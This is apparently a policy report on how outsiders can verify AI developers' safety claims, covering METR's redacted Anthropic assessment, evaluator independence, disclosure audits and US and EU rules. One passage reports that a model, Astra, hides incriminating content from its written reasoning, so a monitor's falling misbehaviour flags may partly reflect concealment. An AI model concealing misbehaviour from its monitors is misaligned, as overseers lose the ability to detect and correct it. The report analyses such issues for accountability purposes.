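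| METR's conclusion | Evidence the public can read | What readers have to take from METR |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is about twice as fast as before | The AECI estimate of 1.9, with its interval | A wide range of other evidence that progress had sped up |
| Most of the speed-up now comes from AI | Staff polls and interviews, and METR's statement that training compute didn't cause it | Most of the reasons for attributing it to AI |
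| No serious obstacle is in sight for 12 months | METR's description of its own doubts | The analysis of particular obstacles |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the redactions behind the first two rows. Cotra works at METR but had no part in this project and saw only the public version.

Anthropic told METR that the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a longer defence by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He wrote that the causes of the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

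This is a good reason to hide which methods worked. If a new way of training models had doubled Anthropic's progress, describing it would help every competitor. It is a less obvious reason to hide the size of the speed-up, but KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR said the redactions also limited how it could communicate more detailed estimates. Competitors might use a breakdown by research area to decide where to put their effort, so even this redaction may be justified. Readers can't judge whether it is, because METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

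Readers can give some weight to METR's statements about redactions, because METR is willing to complain. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to the conclusions. The November assessment of Anthropic opens with nearly the opposite statement, so METR evidently doesn't use one standard sentence for every client.

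The hypothetical evaluator would benefit from the same right. If the developer insisted that its token limit was a trade secret, she could still write: "The score of 35% is correct. We do not think it supports the conclusion, for a reason the developer has redacted." Readers could not check her reasoning, but the developer could no longer present her visit as an endorsement.

### What readers can still check

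An outsider can recompute part of the result from released models. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher because METR added newer, unreleased models. The two figures are compatible, since 1.7 lies well within METR's interval. But thezvi argues that the released models alone are also consistent with Anthropic having made a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise progressed at the old rate. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and outsiders can't test those.

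Outsiders may be able to test the unreleased models later. METR called three of them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and the last finished training in September or October. If Anthropic releases these models and says which is which, outsiders can run public tests on them and see whether the scores are as high as the index implied. As Llama 4 showed, this works only if the released version is the one the developer tested.

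Other checks look for consistency. Cotra asked whether a doubling of progress could fit with staff who say they are 12 times as productive. Her argument has four steps:

1. A model's abilities depend on training compute and on better methods, which let a developer get more from the same compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve by more than twice the old rate to double overall progress. She allows a range of two to three times.
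2. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own time. If the two matter equally, and experimental compute doesn't speed up, work has to go faster by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Easy discoveries run out sooner when research goes faster, so the same pace takes more and more work to sustain.
4. Allowing for this, researchers might now need to work about ten times as fast, which is close to the 12 that they reported.

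The second step depends heavily on the assumption of equal importance. If s is the required improvement in methods and a is the share that researchers' work contributes, then

required speed-up in work = s^(1/a)

If *a* is one half, the range is 4 to 9. If *a* is one third, the range is 8 to 27, and if it is two thirds, the range is about 3 to 5. The staff's figure of 12 therefore fits some reasonable assumptions but not others, and METR considered that figure very weak evidence. Cotra says her own estimate is very uncertain. Her calculation shows that the two published figures can both be true, but it can't replace the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

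She also compared METR's findings with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the company's safety commitments and includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic crosses it when progress is twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Readers can't confirm this from the public numbers, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. METR also warned that Anthropic's earlier growth may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look more impressive than it is.

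Anthropic itself wrote in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. A company can face legal penalties for misleading investors, so Anthropic has more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post, though "may" makes this a weak claim. Investors might also welcome news that a company has doubled its pace, just as some customers might welcome Astra's "Critical" rating.

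### Whether METR was free to disagree

METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for this work, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. METR's *Featured Research* discloses that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Even under a ban on fees, an evaluator could be tempted to soften a finding so that the company will invite it back.

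The best evidence of METR's independence is that it has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It objected that the report's staff survey had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and it thought the argument had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access three months later.

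Alongside its November assessment, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covered the August risk report. METR agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. It had read both the public and private versions of the report and said that the public one understated the speed-up overall. Someone who had read only the public version could not have made that comparison, which bears directly on d, the chance that a developer's published verdict hides bad news.

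METR also tells readers which kinds of private evidence it used. For its 2025 pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR listed existing internal documents, written answers and interviews, and tried to mark each conclusion that depended on them. For an updated review of the February report, it listed an internal review, some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs of faster research, and the survey's questions. It had also seen five passages that Anthropic cut from the public version. Readers can't check the evidence from a list like this, but they can see what to ask Anthropic for.

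Readers could learn more if a second evaluator, with no ties to METR, studied the same files and wrote its own report. If the two evaluators disagreed, the public would know how much their conclusions depend on judgement. They could also agree and both be wrong, especially if the same two Anthropic researchers guided them through the data.

### Who may publish without permission

On October 15, while METR's assessment was still under way, Anthropic announced a broader arrangement. CNA reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. McCandlish says the November assessment began well before this arrangement and is separate from it, so the assessment can't show how the arrangement works.

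Anthropic plans three tiers of outside evaluators. First-tier evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Second-tier evaluators see more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but they can publicly challenge the redactions. METR is in the third tier, with similar publishing rights and access like an employee's.

The new contract may let readers see more than the old one did. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public. Under the new contract, it can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices, and can require only "narrowly defined" redactions, though how narrow won't be clear until the first reports come out.

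SecureBio, the nonprofit that also tested Astra, is in the first tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing only the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. A specialist may find more in one chapter than a generalist would in the whole report. But because SecureBio needs approval to publish, a favourable review would be weaker evidence than an identical one from METR. Readers at least know about the review, so they would notice if it never came out. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish afterwards, which could encourage SecureBio to work carefully but also to avoid antagonising Anthropic.

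Developers and evaluators bargain over the rights in these contracts. According to CNA, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared findings would leak trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic later became more open. Both companies still choose their own evaluators, which experts worried about independence consider a problem. An evaluator that insists on publishing freely may not get the job, and the public would never hear about it.

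### Whether the developer acts on the findings

An evaluator's criticism can be correct without changing what a developer does. METR's criticism in May gave Anthropic time to improve its next risk report, but METR found that the public version of the August report still understated the speed-up. In November, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis and take new steps on safety and security. That promise isn't evidence that Anthropic changed its plans because of METR, especially as the company had already been preparing for faster progress. To show that METR influenced its plans, Anthropic would have to say what it had intended to do before METR's report and what it did differently afterwards.

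Somebody with power over the company could also read the evidence that the public can't see. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a redacted version. They also propose a body that would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. In the meantime, thezvi wants the US Congress to subpoena METR's full report. Members of Congress might understand its 100 pages less well than METR does, but Anthropic wouldn't have chosen them, and they could require Anthropic to answer questions that it was free not to answer for METR.

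## What developers publish and what rules require

A developer could publish most of what an outsider needs to check the invented 35% without helping an attacker or a competitor. Several groups have tried to count how often real developers publish this information. Their percentages are easy to misread because the groups examined different documents, applied different standards, and rarely focused on danger tests.

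### The Evaluation Cards audit

In an audit released in June 2026, Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of published results lack a setting needed for a rerun. They gathered 101,955 results on 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, other repositories and community contributions. The results covered 50,461 distinct combinations of model, benchmark and metric.

For ordinary question-and-answer tests, the audit looked for only two settings: the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words, and the maximum output length. For tests in which the model acts as an agent, it also looked for the harness, the evaluation plan and the evaluation limits. The audit failed 48,698 combinations because they lacked at least one of the items it looked for. The output limit was missing from 95.6% of combinations and the temperature from 93.9%. The evaluation plan and limits were missing from every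 agentic test.

This standard is low. A result could meet it even if the developer didn't report the wording of the prompts or the hardware, and an outsider might still be unable to repeat the test. But the settings it covers can matter a great deal. In the invented test, the 100,000-token limit decided the verdict.

The audit covers only what reached its database, so a blank may mean that the developer never disclosed the setting, or that it did so in a document the software didn't capture. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the audit found that developers supplied 0.0% of the basic settings. A figure of exactly zero suggests that at least some of the blanks result from how the data was collected.

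Only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs in the database, so readers had no second number to compare. Many of the 5,816 models are obscure, and nobody else had much reason to test them. Famous models get more attention. For example, the database held 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organisations, and only 27 came from the developer.

Organisations that test the same model on the same benchmark often report different scores. Reuel and colleagues found 181 groups of results in which several organisations had reported the same metric for the same model and benchmark. They flagged 94 of these groups (51.9%) because the highest and lowest scores were more than 5% of the metric's scale apart, which is five points on a test marked out of 100. GPT-5's published scores on one set of 500 mathematics problems ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%.

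The paper also reports that any metric disagreed in only 7.2% of the roughly 900 pairs with more than one reporter. Most of these 900 or so pairs presumably had no metric that two organisations had both reported, so their results could not disagree. The 51.9% is therefore a better guide to how often comparable numbers differ, though it comes from a small and unusual part of the database.

Some of the flagged disagreements may not be real. The software has to match different names for the same benchmark, and a manual check found it was correct for 77.4% of benchmark names, compared with 98.3% for models and 86.7% for metrics. One flagged case is Llama 3.2, which scored 20.9% on a knowledge test according to one organisation and 61.8% according to another. Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, so the two organisations may have tested different models.

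The 5% rule also doesn't account for chance. Suppose two testers each make 200 independent attempts with a model that succeeds 35% of the time. Their scores will differ by more than five percentage points in over a quarter of cases, even if neither made a mistake.

Reuel and colleagues keep a live version of the audit online. It now covers 134,652 combinations, of which 78% leave at least one setting undisclosed, and disagreement between parties is at 21%. These figures look much better than June's, but they aren't good evidence that developers have become more open, because the collection is much larger now and the definitions may have changed.

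### How far the audit applies to danger tests

Developers report danger tests differently from general benchmarks. A leaderboard entry may be a single number, while a system card can contain several pages on one biology test. The 96.5% figure could therefore be too pessimistic for danger tests, especially since the audit may miss details that developers give only in a card's text.

The 98.2% figure could be too optimistic. Anyone can run a public mathematics test, but no second party can report results on a private set of questions about biological weapons unless its owner shares it. In the audit, developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks and 15.1% on agentic ones. But the safety category consists of published tests of such things as toxic language and harm avoidance. The invented hacking test is agentic, and its tasks were private at first.

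Readers also need information about danger tests that the audit's rerun check doesn't cover, such as which safeguards were on and who chose the threshold. A developer could disclose the temperature and output limit of every test and still leave readers unable to judge the claim that "the model is below the threshold".

### Studies of individual claims

Two papers presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 started from developers' claims instead of their scores. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on the OECD's policy principles. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 24 reports from HELM, a suite of standard tests. Overall, 38.1% of the claims were well supported and 20.1% were unsubstantiated. Safety claims did worse, with 26.3% well supported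 and 28.1% unsubstantiated.

The paper gives an interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the overall share of well-supported claims, almost exactly the interval for 412 independent claims. But the claims probably aren't independent, because they came from only 92 documents, and a company that documents one claim carefully probably does the same for the next. The true uncertainty is therefore probably larger, as with the repeated attempts at each hacking task.

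The sample limits the 26.3% figure more than the interval does. Hugging Face mostly hosts downloadable models, and their cards range from long technical reports to a few lines by a volunteer. The figure therefore doesn't measure the share of safety claims in OpenAI's or Anthropic's system cards that prove correct.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 frontier developers to see whether a reader could validate each claim using only what the developer had released alongside it. By the study's six-part rubric, 21% of the claims were directly verifiable, though with so few claims the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 33%. Most of the failures came from ambiguous wording or incomplete descriptions of the test, which developers could fix with very little effort, or from lack of access to what a checker would need.

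Neither study shows that the unsupported claims are false. When the invented developer published only its claim of 35%, the claim was accurate, but both studies would have failed it.

### The Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, covering topics from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 the year before and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in the middle, averaging 36.

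Part of the fall comes from changes to the index, which added new companies and revised its indicators. But companies that appeared in both years also lost points. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, Meta's by 29 and Mistral's by 37, while Anthropic's fell by only 5 and Google's by 6. Some companies stopped disclosing information they had previously published. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

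A company's total transparency score is a poor guide to how well it reports tests for dangerous capabilities. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* breaks down OpenAI's total and gives the company one point across the first 29 indicators. These cover training data and computing power, which developers guard closely. A company could score badly on them and still describe its biology tests in full.

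Wan and colleagues found that companies generally disclose that they tested their models for abilities and risks, and report the results. But companies often say little about their methods and give too little detail for outsiders to reproduce the results. Only some let third parties test a model before release, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

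Companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher on the index than companies, including Anthropic, whose information the researchers had to find themselves. Companies in the second group may have lost some points because the researchers missed facts published somewhere obscure.

### The only detailed gradings of danger tests

Reed and colleagues graded what three reports from spring 2025 disclosed about chemical and biological tests, using STREAM, the reporting standard described earlier. Combining the best features of all three reports, they counted 16 of 23 criteria as met, including eight that no report met in full. Any single test was reported much less completely.

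| Report | Test | Criteria met in full or in part |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | Errors in laboratory instructions | 11 of 20 |
| OpenAI's o3 | Long written questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

The two o3 rows come from the same document, so reporting quality varied within a company as well as between companies. All three developers used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals and no human scores, while the other two gave human scores and no confidence intervals.

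Grading involves judgement. Two of the researchers usually graded each test separately, settled most disagreements by discussion and put the rest to a vote. They had chosen reports among the most detailed of their time, so typical reports were probably worse. But they had the impression that reporting had become more detailed over time, and the models are now well over a year old.

Under STREAM, a report can still get credit for a detail that the developer leaves out because it is sensitive, provided that a third party attests to it. A report could therefore get full marks without showing readers everything.

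A standard of this kind can't reveal a danger that a developer didn't test for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison of eight developers, credits Anthropic with running its final tests on the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, but also notes that the company concentrated on biological risks and had no internal or external tests for chemical ones.

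### Three claims from recent system cards

The cards from the second half of 2026 better show current practice, though they can't be used to estimate an industry-wide percentage. The table classifies three of their claims using the four levels of disclosure.

| Claim | What outsiders have | What they can check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra has reached "Critical" for hacking (OpenAI) | The conclusion, the method of some tests, and limited access to the model | ExploitBench is public, but only approved users get Astra's most advanced hacking abilities |
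| Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | The conclusion, the number of tasks and the comparison model | Astra's behaviour on other tasks, since these were internal |
| Claude Opus 5 is well below the skill needed to run an influence campaign alone (Anthropic) | The conclusion and part of the method | Whether the product refuses such tasks, but not whether it could do them |

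OpenAI says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them on many well-defended systems without a person directing each step. Astra's score on ExploitBench was perfect, so readers can infer without the raw results that it got full marks on every task, but they can't tell how it solved them.

Outsiders would need access to the model to test the rest. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a group of testers would get the advanced hacking abilities first, followed by users of Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders. Both groups could try the model on systems they know well and publish what they find, if OpenAI's terms allow it. Ordinary customers can't run these tests, but they have less reason to doubt this claim than they would a reassuring one.

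**Misbehaviour.** The second claim is reassuring, so it needs more support. It comes from a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding tool. With so many tasks, chance is unlikely to explain the halving in flags unless flags were very rare. But according to the same card, Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. If the flags depended on that reasoning, they could have fallen partly because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

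OpenAI acknowledges this problem but says its other tests also show better behaviour. A sample of transcripts, including some that the monitor didn't flag, would help outsiders judge how much of the fall is real. OpenAI may be unable to release its staff's coding sessions, but an appointed evaluator could read them.

The third claim, about influence campaigns, is also reassuring, but it rests on tests of the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5. Outsiders can't run that version, so they can test only Anthropic's separate claim that the finished model refuses such tasks.

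Anyone checking a card should also record the date they read it. OpenAI's change log for Astra lists edits on three days in September. On September 9, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training, rewrote a section on models that reason about how they will be graded, and removed a chart from that section. On September 22, it noted that it had updated some of its alignment tests and put Astra's new results in an appendix. OpenAI also warns in the card that its figures for older models may come from later versions of those models. A reader who compares Sol's score in the Astra card with the one published at Sol's launch may therefore be comparing two versions of Sol.

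Outside evaluators now publish some results in their own reports. SecureBio reports that an OpenAI model identified only as "Pre-Release Checkpoint 2" scored 52.0% ± 0.3% on SecureBio's virology test. SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, saw no refusals, and found that the model beat every human expert who had taken it. Even if the 0.3 is a single standard error, a test would need about 28,000 questions to measure a score near 50% that precisely. The margin must therefore describe how much the score varied between runs, not how much it might change with different questions.

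METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* appears beside a list of the organisation's evaluation reports, including one on Claude Opus 5.5 dated September 22, 2026. The list marks which evaluations METR did in partnership with the developer.

### What California requires

Developers have published all of this out of habit, because of competition and, increasingly, because the law requires it. A law can require a developer to give evidence to the public, to a regulator or to an outside evaluator, and the choice of recipient makes a big difference to someone who wants to check a claim.

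California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, mainly requires public disclosure. It applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and has stricter rules for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers have to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they also have to publish a report that summarises their risk assessments, gives the results and describes how far third-party evaluators were involved.

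The law requires summaries, so the invented developer might comply by writing: "We tested the model on 40 hacking tasks. It succeeded in 35% of attempts, below our threshold of 50%. No third party was involved." That is much better than the original sentence, but it doesn't mention the token limit or the five impossible tasks. The law also covers only catastrophic risks, defined as those that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. It would usually not cover a model that helps someone break into one small clinic.

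Developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years, so the evidence should still exist if a dispute arises later.

SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It bars large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

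Sincerity alone won't protect a developer that runs a weak test, because its claims must also be reasonable. Under California's wording, the state could argue that it wasn't reasonable to call a model safe after cutting off 40 of its 200 attempts. The word "misleading" may also cover a true number that gives a false impression. Courts will have to decide how far to accept either argument.

The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, a false verdict was worth $100 million to the developer, so a single maximum penalty wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be caught.

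Cooley's *New state AI laws create dual misrepresentation risk* (2026) warns that developers now make statements about AI to several audiences, through channels that include safety frameworks, incident reports, earnings calls and marketing. If the statements conflict, a company could be liable under securities, fraud or consumer protection law as well as an AI law. The law firm points out that this kind of liability isn't new, but the AI laws create many more specific statements to compare. Outsiders can do some of that comparison without access to test transcripts. For example, they could notice if a developer told investors that its model outperforms professional hackers but told the public that the model is harmless.

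Separately from what they publish, developers must report serious safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers also send the office summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The public can't obtain these summaries through a records request. The law protects employees who report certain dangers or violations. An employee who knows that the developer made eight attempts at each task and kept the worst five could tell the authorities without publishing anything.

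### New York and the records of a test

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and to keep those records for as long as the model was in use plus five years. The records would have stayed with the developer, so ordinary readers would have seen no more than before, but an investigator could have demanded them. A developer that had already recorded every setting would also have had less reason to leave the settings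 out of its system card.

### The European Code and five random samples

The European Union asks developers for the most detailed evidence, but most of it goes to a regulator. Its AI Act sets duties for companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show they comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to send the European Commission's AI Office a model report for each model the chapter covers.

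The report covers most of what outsiders would want to know about a test's method. The developer has to give all relevant results, describe the tasks and scoring, explain how it got the model to perform, and compare the scores with human ones where appropriate. It also has to explain why it considers the risk acceptable and what could invalidate that explanation. This last requirement is close to the "falsification" conditions that Reed and colleagues couldn't find in any report.

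The Code also requires developers to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, as well as any transcripts that were particularly important for understanding a risk. The AI Office can ask for more.

Five samples from the invented test would be surprisingly informative. Of the 200 attempts, 25 were at impossible tasks and 40 others ran out of tokens. The chance that five random transcripts include at least one attempt from either group is

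1 − C(135, 5) / C(200, 5) = 86%

The chance is 49% for the impossible tasks alone and 68% for the token limit alone. An official who saw one attempt stop partway through a promising attack couldn't tell whether this had happened 10 times or 100, but would know what to ask next. This assumes the developer really chose the transcripts at random and the official could recognise a promising attack.

The public gets much less information. Signatories agree to publish a summary of the model report if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive information. The AI Office doesn't certify that a model is safe when it receives a report, so its silence isn't an endorsement and may only mean that it hasn't read the transcripts yet.

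The penalties are larger than California's. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine these companies up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving it incorrect or misleading information in response to a request. If the hypothetical developer had a turnover of $10 billion, the maximum fine would be $300 million. If it stood to gain $100 million from a false verdict and expected the maximum fine, it would be deterred if it thought the chance of being caught was more than one in three. An office that holds the transcripts is much more likely to catch a false verdict than a reader who has only a one-sentence summary.

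There is little sign so far that the Code has improved companies' published test reports. Wan and colleagues found that signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on transparency, but mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. Their index came out only a few months after the Code, and it can't measure what companies send privately to the AI Office.

### Auditors and the White House accord

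Appointed evaluators have the weakest legal position. NPR reports that the AI Act recommends that large developers use third-party evaluators but doesn't require it, and that no current law makes such evaluations compulsory. Signatories of the European Code agree to use qualified outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable. SB 53 requires developers to say how far third parties were involved, but it doesn't require them to involve any.

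On September 29, 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They pledged to monitor their systems' abilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge to work with an auditor does not by itself commit them to publish what the auditor finds.

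| Rule | To the public | To a regulator | To an outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety framework; summary of each new model's risk assessments and results | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use | No required access, but the developer must disclose how far third parties were involved |
| EU Code of Practice | A summary of the model report, where necessary | The full model report, with at least five random samples per evaluation | Access for testing, with exceptions |
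| White House accord | The pledge itself | No new legal duty | A voluntary promise to work with an auditor or evaluator |

An evaluator that is promised access to a model may still get little time to test it. SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but it got only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio published its schedule and the reduction in scope because evaluators who follow the standard are expected to disclose their working conditions. Readers can therefore allow for the short schedule, which they could not have done if OpenAI had written in its card only that a third party had tested the model.

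"Independent" can also mean several things. In mid-September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools to companies as part of a separate business relationship. NPR found that neither company's press release acknowledged the possible conflict of interest.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* scored 16 companies on eight White House commitments from 2023, using what the companies had publicly disclosed about their own conduct. The average score was 52%, and the highest was OpenAI's 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Some of those 11 may have had excellent security without disclosing it. The study recommends requiring companies that make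 public commitments to disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are keeping them.
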